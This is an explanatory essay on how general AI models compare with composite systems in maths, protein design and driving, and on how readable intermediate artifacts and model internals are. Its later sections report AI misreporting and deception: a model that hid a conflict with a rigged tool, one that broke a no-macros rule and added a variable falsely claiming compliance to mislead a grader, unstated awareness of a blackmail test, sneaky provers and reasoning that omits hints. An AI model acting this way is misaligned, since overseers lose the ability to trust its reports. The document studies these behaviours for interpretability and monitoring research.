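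That July, an improved AlphaGeometry and a second system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A version of Google's general model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A second network then searched for proofs or disproofs and learned from those Lean accepted. People translated the contest problems by hand. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

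General models caught up a year later. At the 2025 olympiad, a version of Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Specialised systems had improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines a Lean proof search, a model that reasons in ordinary language and a geometry program, also solved five. The general models matched the best composite system in the contest but did not beat it. However, they needed no translation into Lean and could do many other kinds of work.

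By autumn 2026 the contests no longer separated the best systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the general model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. The better test was whether AI could prove theorems that nobody had proved, and three sets of results show how far general models got without specialised help.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The company used an internal model. According to its timetable, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and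 check it. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the number of agents. The system was composite and very large, but its intelligence came from a general model run many times, and Lean was used after the agents had found the argument.

A month later OpenAI released hundreds of results from the internal model. They are the strongest evidence in mathematics for Shah's view, because the company told reporters that a single agent had produced most of them from a single prompt (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) converts this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens, far too few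 for another swarm of 10,000 agents.

Leech and colleagues count 372 problems in the release, or 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Here too, Lean was used to check results afterwards, and only 42% came with a complete Lean proof at first. OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired fourteen others, which is not unusual for new mathematics.

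The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came from a third arrangement, in which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months. He chose the line of attack by analogy with a simpler case, and Claude worked out much of the technical argument, including parts outside his expertise. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and covers a more general statement, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. No paper accompanied it (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed that the code proves the original hypothesis.

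A general model found the argument in all three cases. One agent working alone produced most of the October results, but the September proof took a swarm of agents, and the November proof needed an expert who knew where to look. Lean, which is not a neural network and only checks proofs, was the only part of AlphaProof that all three arrangements kept.

The change also affected which part of the work can be read. AlphaProof worked entirely in Lean, so its search and its proof were in the same checkable language. The internal OpenAI model apparently reasoned in ordinary language, and OpenAI published prompts and summaries of its attempts for only ten of the October results. In September, the Lean proof did not even match the written one, according to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that Torres describes. Alpöge's proof avoids that mismatch because it has no written version.

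### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and many drugs are proteins that bind to a target in the body. Designers of these proteins, called binders, usually divide the work among narrow models. A generator proposes a shape that should fit against the target. A second model chooses a sequence of amino acids likely to fold into that shape. A third predicts the structure of the finished design together with its target, and the designers order laboratory tests only if the prediction looks good. The information passed between steps consists of a set of coordinates, a sequence and some confidence scores.

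Until recently, a person had to run these models, choose the part of the target to aim at and select the final candidates. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic gave that work to general models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview received the names of 16 target proteins, a computing budget and a prompt of about 16,000 words. Over 24 to 48 hours, they researched the targets, installed and ran open-source design models, and returned 30 ranked designs for each target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins without knowing which model or campaign each design came from.

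One target gave unusable measurements. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the other 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs for those 15 bound (27%). For one target, the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 new designs in a recent open competition. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, has hosted several such competitions and reported that Claude's hit rates were higher than in any of them.

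Here a general model, Claude, used narrow models rather than replacing them. It took over the human expert's role, choosing where to aim, how to divide the budget and what to discard. Ten generators contributed shapes, led by PXDesign with 358 designs and RFdiffusion3 with 267. Of the 1,315 designs whose origin can be traced in the released records, 1,133 have sequences written by a single model, SolubleMPNN. Three structure predictors ranked the candidates.

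OpenAI went further in November 2026. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes GPT-6 models that produce the designs themselves, through reasoning and general-purpose code. To design a binder for a protein called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the contact. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and filtered the candidates. Of 322 designs tested, 35 bound, or about 11%. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a narrow generator from 2023.

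| Campaign | Source of the shapes | Source of the sequences | Filter | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, original paper | Narrow model | Narrow model | Narrow model | 19% |
| Claude, August 2026 | Ten narrow models that Claude ran | Narrow models | Three narrow models | 27% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Narrow model | Narrow models | 11% |

The rows aren't a controlled comparison. The targets differed, and some proteins are far easier to bind than others. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, 18 were for one target and one was for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary. Claude's campaigns also varied with the budget. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 26.7% with $50,000 for 14 targets in one session (about $3,600 per target), and 35.1% with up to $10,000 for one target. Even so, the laboratory data so far give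 no reason to replace the narrow generators with a general model.

A second experiment gave GPT-6 the other half of the job, choosing new sequences for parts of known antibodies. Of 182 redesigned sequences for binding loops, 128 (70%) bound, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies (66%) still bound their targets. Those rates are high, but the starting structures already worked. No GPT-6 model did the whole job, from the target to the final list of candidates, in either experiment.

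Computer benchmarks favour the general models more. On MotifBench, a test of building a protein around a fixed fragment, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's strongest internal model met the standard, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. It successfully fitted small molecules into proteins in 93% of cases, against 50% for the narrow model DiffDock-L. oaoage lists OpenAI's own caveats, including that the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence and may have memorised some of the benchmark answers. Claude had already used RFdiffusion3 in August, so beating the original RFdiffusion doesn't show that a general model beats the best narrow one.

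Developers are still improving the narrow models. Biohub, a research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund, released a new structure predictor and a protein language model in May 2026, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Some narrow models now also handle several design steps. *Latent-X* (2025) describes an integrated design process about ten times as fast as existing multi-step pipelines. This is Shah's prediction on a small scale, because the interface between steps disappears inside a narrow model. Claude's campaigns suggest that using separate models for shape and sequence still works, though, since only 50 of the 1,315 traced designs had both from the same generator.

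A generator like RFdiffusion starts from random noise and removes it gradually until a protein shape remains, but it gives no reason for the shape. The record of Claude's campaigns includes the generator, the sequence model, the scores for each design and Claude's notes on its choices, so a biologist can tell which tool produced a failed binder but not why the tool produced that shape. GPT-6.2 wrote out a hypothesis about the contact between two proteins and then code to test it, and a biologist can argue with that hypothesis. In this field, the general model may be easier to understand than the specialised one, provided the written hypothesis actually determined the design.

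A general orchestrator also has weaknesses that a fixed program avoids. Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench*, a set of 76 protein design tasks from Duke University, scores agents on how well they run specialised tools. The best agents beat a hard-coded pipeline, and the leading one scored 60.4 points, close to a human expert's 61.2. But agents called evaluation tools at only 14% of the expert's rate. With guidance, they covered more of the kinds of tool they needed but still did not evaluate as deeply as an expert. Claude's prompt addressed this directly. It required at least 50 shapes from each of seven generators for every target, specified which score to rank by, and devoted about a third of its length to delegation and verification. Anthropic had revised such sections over several test campaigns before the ones it reported, so the result depended partly on people who knew how to run a design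 campaign, as well as on the models.

### Driving

Engineers first built self-driving cars as chains of separate modules. A perception module turned signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. A prediction module estimated where each object would go, and a planning module, often made up largely of hand-written rules, chose a path. After a car hit a pedestrian, an engineer could check whether the list had included that person. But the later modules couldn't use anything the list left out, such as where the pedestrian was looking.

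UniAD, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2023, kept separate modules but trained them together. The modules tracked objects, mapped the road, forecast motion, predicted which areas would be occupied, and planned the car's path. They passed each other lists of numbers instead of finished object lists, but each could also turn its numbers into something a person can view, such as boxes around vehicles or lines for lanes. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, UniAD's planned path was on average about 1.03 metres from the human driver's, roughly half the error of an earlier camera-based end-to-end planner.

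That benchmark was a poor measure of driving. Later in 2023, Zhai and colleagues showed that a very simple network could match such errors using only the car's own recent motion, without camera or lidar data. Most of the recorded drives were uneventful, so continuing as before was a good prediction. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether readable modules reduce performance. UniAD's boxes also have a limitation that the revenue pipeline's record didn't. The planner uses only the numbers the boxes are computed from, so a correct box doesn't prove that the planner used the information about the pedestrian.

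By 2025 every leading company used learned networks throughout, but they disagreed about which parts should remain separate. Tesla kept the least separation. In early 2024, version 12 of its driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with one network trained on video clips. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained the reasons in October 2025. He said it is hard to write rules for weighing a drive through a large puddle against briefly entering the oncoming lane, and easier to learn this from human drivers. He also said that any interface between perception and planning loses information. For example, a car needs to know whether animals near the road intend to cross, but a list of objects has no obvious field for that. He added that an end-to-end network can still produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of its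 surroundings, which engineers use to look for faults.

Wayve, a British company, makes a similar case for one learned model, but puts more weight on generalisation. It argues that a model that isn't programmed for particular streets can learn to drive in new cities and in cars from different manufacturers. Wayve planned to supply Nissan from 2027 and to test driverless taxis in London with Uber. It has also trained models that describe their driving in English, but the car doesn't use these descriptions to steer.

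Waymo, Google's sister company, took a middle course. Its December 2025 article describes a large model whose parts exchange learned numbers and train together. One part fuses the sensor signals for quick reactions, and another, trained using Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The system also produces compact, structured outputs, including objects and road elements. A separate layer in the car uses such information to check the model's proposed path. Waymo argues that the structured outputs help engineers validate, evaluate and simulate the system, while the learned connections preserve information that a list of objects would lose.

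Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, argues most openly for a composite design and borrows the engineering term "compound AI system" for it. Its founder Amnon Shashua and his colleagues point out that human driving data contains both common mistakes, like rolling through a stop sign, and rare but correct behaviour. A network trained to imitate drivers can't easily tell the two apart. Mobileye also builds one perception system on cameras and another on radar and lidar, so that a fault in one is less likely to appear in the other.

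Around its learned parts, Mobileye places a set of explicit rules that it calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2c

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car, v₂ the speed of the car ahead and ρ the reaction time. The following car may accelerate at up to a during the reaction time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than c. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 40 metres. A planned gap of 30 metres therefore breaks the rule, and anyone can check the calculation. But the speeds come from the perception system. If it wrongly estimates the speed of the car ahead at 25 metres per second, the calculated minimum falls to about 26 metres and the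 30-metre gap passes. As with the type checks on the extractor, a readable rule can be applied correctly and still give the wrong result because its inputs are wrong.

Experience on the road slightly favours keeping some of the structure. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to several other cities. Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. But Waymo's cars also had lidar and detailed maps, and the company had worked on driverless cars for much longer. No company has run the two designs in the same car on the same streets and published the results. All four companies abandoned the old chain of hand-written modules, which supports Shah on that point, but the evidence doesn't show that removing the remaining structured outputs and checks would make a car safer.

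### The narrow parts that remain

Accuracy justifies fewer narrow components than it used to, but it is still the main reason to use narrow models in protein design, especially for predicting structures, where OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 is weak. Combining predictors also improves accuracy. Before Claude's campaigns, Anthropic compared several predictors on 3,532 earlier designs with known laboratory results. It scored them by average precision, which is higher when a predictor ranks the true binders near the top. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55 and an ensemble of three newer predictors scored 0.66. Each synthesis and measurement costs money, so a better ranking yields more binders for the same budget.

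Checking is a different reason to use narrow tools, and it seems likely to last longer. Lean, compilers and test suites stayed in use after the systems around them became general. The contest filter in o1-ioi was also a checker, and it gave more than twice the gain of the system's clustering and ranking. These programs don't share the model's blind spots, whereas a second copy of the model would. They are still needed when a general model can do arithmetic or find proofs. If anything, a model that produces hundreds of results at once needs more checking, and people can't do it all by hand.

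Speed matters most when a system must respond within a fraction of a second. Waymo trains large models, then uses them to train smaller ones that run in the car. Code editors such as Cursor use small models to suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types. In protein design, faster models let designers screen more candidates. A fast variant of the predictor ESMFold2 ranked known binders about as well as the full version, scoring 0.62 against 0.61.

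Small language models could also take over routine steps inside agents, such as choosing a tool, filling in a form or summarising a page. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia made this case in a position paper of June 2025. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. After examining three open-source agents, they also estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls to large ones. They based this on reading how the agents work, and didn't replace the models and measure the results. Nvidia also publishes its own small models. A general agent's hardest calls probably determine whether it succeeds.

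The possible saving is smaller than the price difference suggests. Suppose an agent makes ten calls that cost one unit each, and a model at a twentieth of the price takes over six of them. The run now costs

4 × 1 + 6 × 0.05 = 4.3 units

which is a saving of 57%. Even a free small model could save no more than 60%, because the four remaining calls still go to the large model. Now suppose that the small model also fails on one more call in a hundred than the large one did, and that any failure spoils the run. About 6% of the runs that would otherwise have worked now fail. If something detects every failure and starts again, the cost per successful run rises to about 4.6 units, which is still a good bargain. If nothing detects the failures, the company has accepted more wrong answers in return for a lower bill.

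The customer support experiment by Kaoudi and Giurgiu also favoured mixing models. But most small language models aren't narrow in the sense that AlphaFold is. Developers typically train a small general model, often on the outputs of a larger one, and then tune it for a task. These models save money on steps whose inputs and outputs are already defined. When they take over work that a large model would have done within its own reasoning, they also create an interface where a person can check that step.

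## What a reader learns from artifacts and from weights

People can usually read the messages that pass between components far more easily than they could read a model's weights. A record of two revenue figures needs no interpretation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) typically needed an hour or two to trace how a model had completed one short prompt, and their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But a message doesn't show why the sender produced it, and studying the weights can help explain that.

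### The edit test

Write m for the record in the revenue pipeline and x for the annual reports. Because the calculator receives only the record, its output is

answer = f(m)

Anything in the reports, and anything that happened inside the extractor, can affect the percentage only by way of m. A writer model that also receives the passages computes something different:

answer = g(m, x)

Here the record may have determined everything or nothing. Anyone who can rerun part of the system can find out:

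1. Save the record from a finished run.
2. Change one value whose effect is easy to calculate. Replacing 473 with 500 should give (500 − 412) / 412, or 21.4%.
3. Rerun only the components that come after the record.
4. Compare the new answer with the predicted one.

If the answer becomes 21.4%, the record controls it. If it stays at 14.8%, the system got the figure from somewhere else, and reading the record doesn't show where the answer came from.

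The test is worth running even when the design seems to leave no other source, because the function f includes the component's own weights. A language model, unlike a calculator, may have learned a large company's revenue from news articles in its training data.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. A model that can see both the record and the passages may reject the edited value of 500 because the passages contradict it, even though it would have relied on the original 473. The failure then shows that a person can't change the answer by correcting the record, but the record may still have played a part in the original run.

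The test gives no evidence about how the extractor produced the number. If the extractor had reproduced 473 from its training data without using the passage, the record would look the same and the edit would still produce 21.4%. The developer could add a field for the extractor's reasons, but the same network would write them, and nothing would force them to match the computation that produced the number.

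### Edits to real systems

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the edit test on 12 open-weight models in *Breaking the Chain*. Each model wrote a structured intermediate result and then made a decision with the original material still in view, as in g(m, x). In a chemistry grading task, the model marked six to eight statements about a student's answer as true or false and then gave a grade. Each statement carried a fixed number of points, so a program could work out the grade that any edited checklist implied. The other tasks were checking a claim through sub-questions, checking a statement against a table by writing a query, and predicting a short Python program's output after tracing its variables.

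The researchers measured how often a model's decision followed from its own checklist, query or trace, and how often it also followed from an edited version. On three of the four tasks, the rate that included the edited version was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. The largest model, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, had the widest gap on the Python task. Its predictions agreed with its own traces in 74% of cases, but they also followed an edited trace in only 16%. It could probably work out the output directly from the program, so the trace didn't determine its answer. On such tasks, a more capable model's written steps can be less informative.

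Models also followed an edit that introduced an error more readily than one that corrected an error. This is the opposite of what a doctor needs when she corrects a mistaken item on a diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to change.

Stronger instructions helped little. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised the share of cases that passed both checks from 52% to 63% on grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model on examples that followed edited structures raised the share to 73% on grading and left it at 29% on fact-checking.

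Handing the last step to a program worked. The model passed its checklist or query to an external tool, which computed the decision, and the gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. Two of the smallest models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on grading because they often built the tool call badly. In the terms used above, this change turns g(m, x) into f(m). It works only where a program can do the last step, which was true of all four tasks by design. Nobody can write such a program for summarising a report. The researchers turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and reasoning models might behave differently.

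A model may call a tool without using what it returns. *CodeV* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures by calling a tool to crop them. When the researchers altered every image the tool returned, two earlier models, Pixel-Reasoner and DeepEyes, behaved much as before. A reader of their logs could have seen a sensible crop followed by a correct answer and wrongly concluded that the crop led to the answer. The CodeV model changed its reasoning and later tool calls much more, so training can affect how much a model uses a tool's output.

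Anthropic researchers found the same thing in a frontier model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an arithmetic problem that Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A user who assumed that the answer came from the code would have been mistaken.

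More often, agents believe their tools too readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results that a web search, a subagent and a code executor returned to 14 models. On average, the agents adopted the false content in more than a third of cases for every tool, and in 68% for web search. They sometimes questioned the result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there, but still passed the false content to the user and rarely gave a warning. This makes agents less accurate, but it also means that the log usually contains the source of the error. Because agents sometimes use a tool's result and sometimes ignore it, you can't tell from the log alone which happened on a particular run.

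When each stage of a pipeline receives the previous stage's document, edits to that document affect later stages. *LegalWorld* (2026) simulates a legal case in stages. The researchers replaced a drafted document with a better or worse version and reran the trial stage. Better drafts improved the later work, and worse drafts damaged it.

Stored artifacts can also become inconsistent with the final answer. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a criterion changed partway through a task. Two versions of a looping agent included the change in the final memo, but each scored only 0.50 for consistency across the stored artifacts. Someone who later read the intermediate files to understand the memo would find material the memo was no longer based on. A fixed graph, which recomputes everything downstream of an edit, kept the files consistent with the memo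 but took 74 seconds, compared with 39 and 31 for the loops.

### Answering subquestions separately

An early experiment at Anthropic tested whether separate contexts make a model's reasoning more faithful (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*). The researchers tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions from four collections, including whether the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members.

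The researchers compared three ways of answering. The first is an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model writes subquestions and answers them one after another in the same context. In the third, called factored decomposition, the model writes subquestions, and a separate fresh call answers each one, seeing only that subquestion. A final call receives the original question with all the sub-answers.

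| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after planted errors | Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

The planted errors tested whether editing the model's reasoning changes its answer. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model gave the same answer more than nine times in ten after someone inserted mistakes into its reasoning. Writing the reasoning as subquestions tripled the share of answers that changed, but it didn't protect the model from biases in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Only answering the subquestions in separate contexts did that, because a call that counts the members of Guster doesn't receive the suggestion. The last call does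 receive the original question, so some bias can still get in there.

Factored decomposition was more faithful than a chain of thought but 4.2 points less accurate. It was still 2.1 points more accurate than the same model answering directly after a few examples. These figures come from a model several generations old, and the loss in accuracy could be larger or smaller now. Even with separate contexts, the planted errors left two thirds of the answers unchanged. Some of those errors may not have mattered to a multiple-choice answer, but others presumably did.

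### A single model's written reasoning

A chain of thought is also an artifact, since people can store, read and edit it. It differs from a message between components because the same network writes and reads each step, and that network still has access to the question and its own internal state.

Researchers have often tested such reasoning by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's choice, they count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

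*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The range across models is still wide enough to show that the reliability of written reasoning depends heavily on the model.

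It also matters which text people read. Reasoning models produce a long stretch of thinking before the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. The answer failed to acknowledge the hint in more than half of these cases, while both the thinking and the answer failed to do so in 11.8%. This matters in multi-agent systems, where a subagent often passes on its answer while its thinking stays in its log.

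Hint tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without writing much. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even if it is incomplete. A monitor looking for misconduct needs only some trace of it in the text.

An edit to a chain of thought can also exaggerate how much the model relied on it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models lists of invented facts and questions that required following a chain of two to six of them. The models stated each link as a numbered step. The researchers then intervened in two ways:

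- They replaced the name in a written step with another name and let the model continue.
- They left the text alone and replaced the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the place where it wrote the step. The new values came from a run in which that step had a different result.

The researchers knew in each case what the answer should become. In a 4-billion-weight model, text edits produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, changes to the activations did so 76.9% of the time, and changes to activations at a random place did so 11.3% of the time. So the written steps mostly carried the computation, but the text edits overstated this by about 11 points. The overstatement was 20 points on the easiest questions and about 7 on the hardest. A smaller model relied on its steps less, and its rate fell from 68% to 30% as the chains grew longer.

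Some of the effect of a text edit probably comes from the model rereading the altered transcript and following it, even if its original computation worked differently. This problem doesn't arise between two components when the receiver gets only the text, because that text is all it knows about the sender's work. The experiment covered two small models and one artificial task, so its percentages may not hold for frontier models.

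### Solutions that people can check

Some readers only want to check an answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that others could verify. They required that a checker accept the model's correct solutions and that no similar model be able to get an incorrect solution past the checker.

The researchers alternated between training two models on school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that convinced it. Each round gave the verifier more deceptive examples to learn from.

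People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the prover had trained only against a small model. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, so the same process produced a model better at misleading people.

Training the prover only for correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues called the accuracy lost by training for checkability a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60%. Legibility here means only that people can judge the solution, not that they can tell how the model reasoned.

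Kim and Lee avoided the tax by dividing the work. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a form the verifier could check while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, they compared the results with a single model trained for both goals:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
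| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This is one of the clearer cases where a composite system makes the output easier to check with almost no loss of accuracy. The 22.3% figure probably exaggerates the advantage, because it is far below the solver's score and the original loss of accuracy was much smaller. Kim and Lee acknowledge that letting the single model reason before writing its solution might have helped it. They also used old, small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

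The translator starts after the solver has finished, so its text may not describe how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee recovered the accuracy by no longer requiring the checkable text to be the solver's reasoning. The translator's text is enough for verifying an answer, but anyone investigating the solver's behaviour has to read the solver's own output, which is harder to follow.

A machine-checked proof is the extreme case of this. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends only on the file, as in f(m), so people can verify the proof without understanding it. Mathematicians could rely on the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it through.

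A mathematician still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on, usually a tiny part of the file. If these don't express the intended claim, Lean will verify the wrong theorem. The September result on fluid motion showed this when its written and formal versions didn't match. If an edit test damages a step the proof needs, Lean rejects the whole file. But the file doesn't record how the model found the argument or why it tried that approach.

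Few other tasks allow this kind of check. Lean could confirm that an increase from 412 to 473 is 14.8%, but not that those figures came from the right lines of the annual reports.

### Reading inside a model

To learn why the extractor swapped two digits, someone has to examine its weights, which are the same for every input, and its activations, which change with each input. Both are hard to read, partly because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

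Lindsey and colleagues worked around this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a second, more readable model that imitates it. The second model uses 30 million features instead of neurons, and many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers compute which features influenced which others and draw the result as an attribution graph. They then group related features by hand and simplify the graph.

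One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers ran an edit test on the intermediate step, which the model never wrote down. They suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the ones for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

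The graphs can also expose a misleading written step. Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine in its head. The prompt said the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the text is consistent because 0.8 × 5 = 4. The graph showed that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for the hint moved the model away from 0.8. A person who only read or edited the text would probably have missed this. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 might well have changed the final answer to 3, in which case the step would have passed the edit test even though the model had made up the value.

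These are selected successes. Roughly three quarters of the prompts gave no satisfying account, and the graphs for the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model did. The graphs also don't explain what the model attends to, so the cosine graph couldn't show why the model used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that examining a model with these methods and finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

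This work probably takes less labour now. A researcher who knows the tool can spot the key parts of a graph in ten minutes and usually understands the whole graph within two hours, but checking that understanding takes longer. *ADAG* (2026) automates the process, from tracing the connections to grouping the parts and describing each group in words.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. Their method, the natural language autoencoder, has two components, both made from copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

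The second component of this composite system sees only a text description, so any information it uses must be in the text, possibly in a form that people would not notice. The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

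The descriptions can still be false, because training rewards useful descriptions whether or not they are true. They often include details that don't appear in the input. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several words and confirm them by other methods.

Some of the descriptions passed an editing test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description included a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, converted the new text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense.

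The method exposed several things that the model's own output didn't contain:

- In the rigged-tool problem, the descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that number for its answer. An attribution graph supported this explanation.
- During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the written output did not.
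- In a safety test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, it declined, and its reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test. The descriptions did.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

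In the last case, researchers traced a strange output to its cause in the training data by reading the model's internals. Messages between components could not have shown this cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". A description in English can mostly be understood without further interpretation, but a person has to judge whether it is true.

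Anthropic also uses internal features for monitoring. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) explains that researchers typically identify the features active in transcripts of worrying behaviour, then use those features as probes to search other transcripts. A probe can run over far more text than anyone could trace by hand, but it finds only the kinds of behaviour that someone has already identified.

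### Models built to be read

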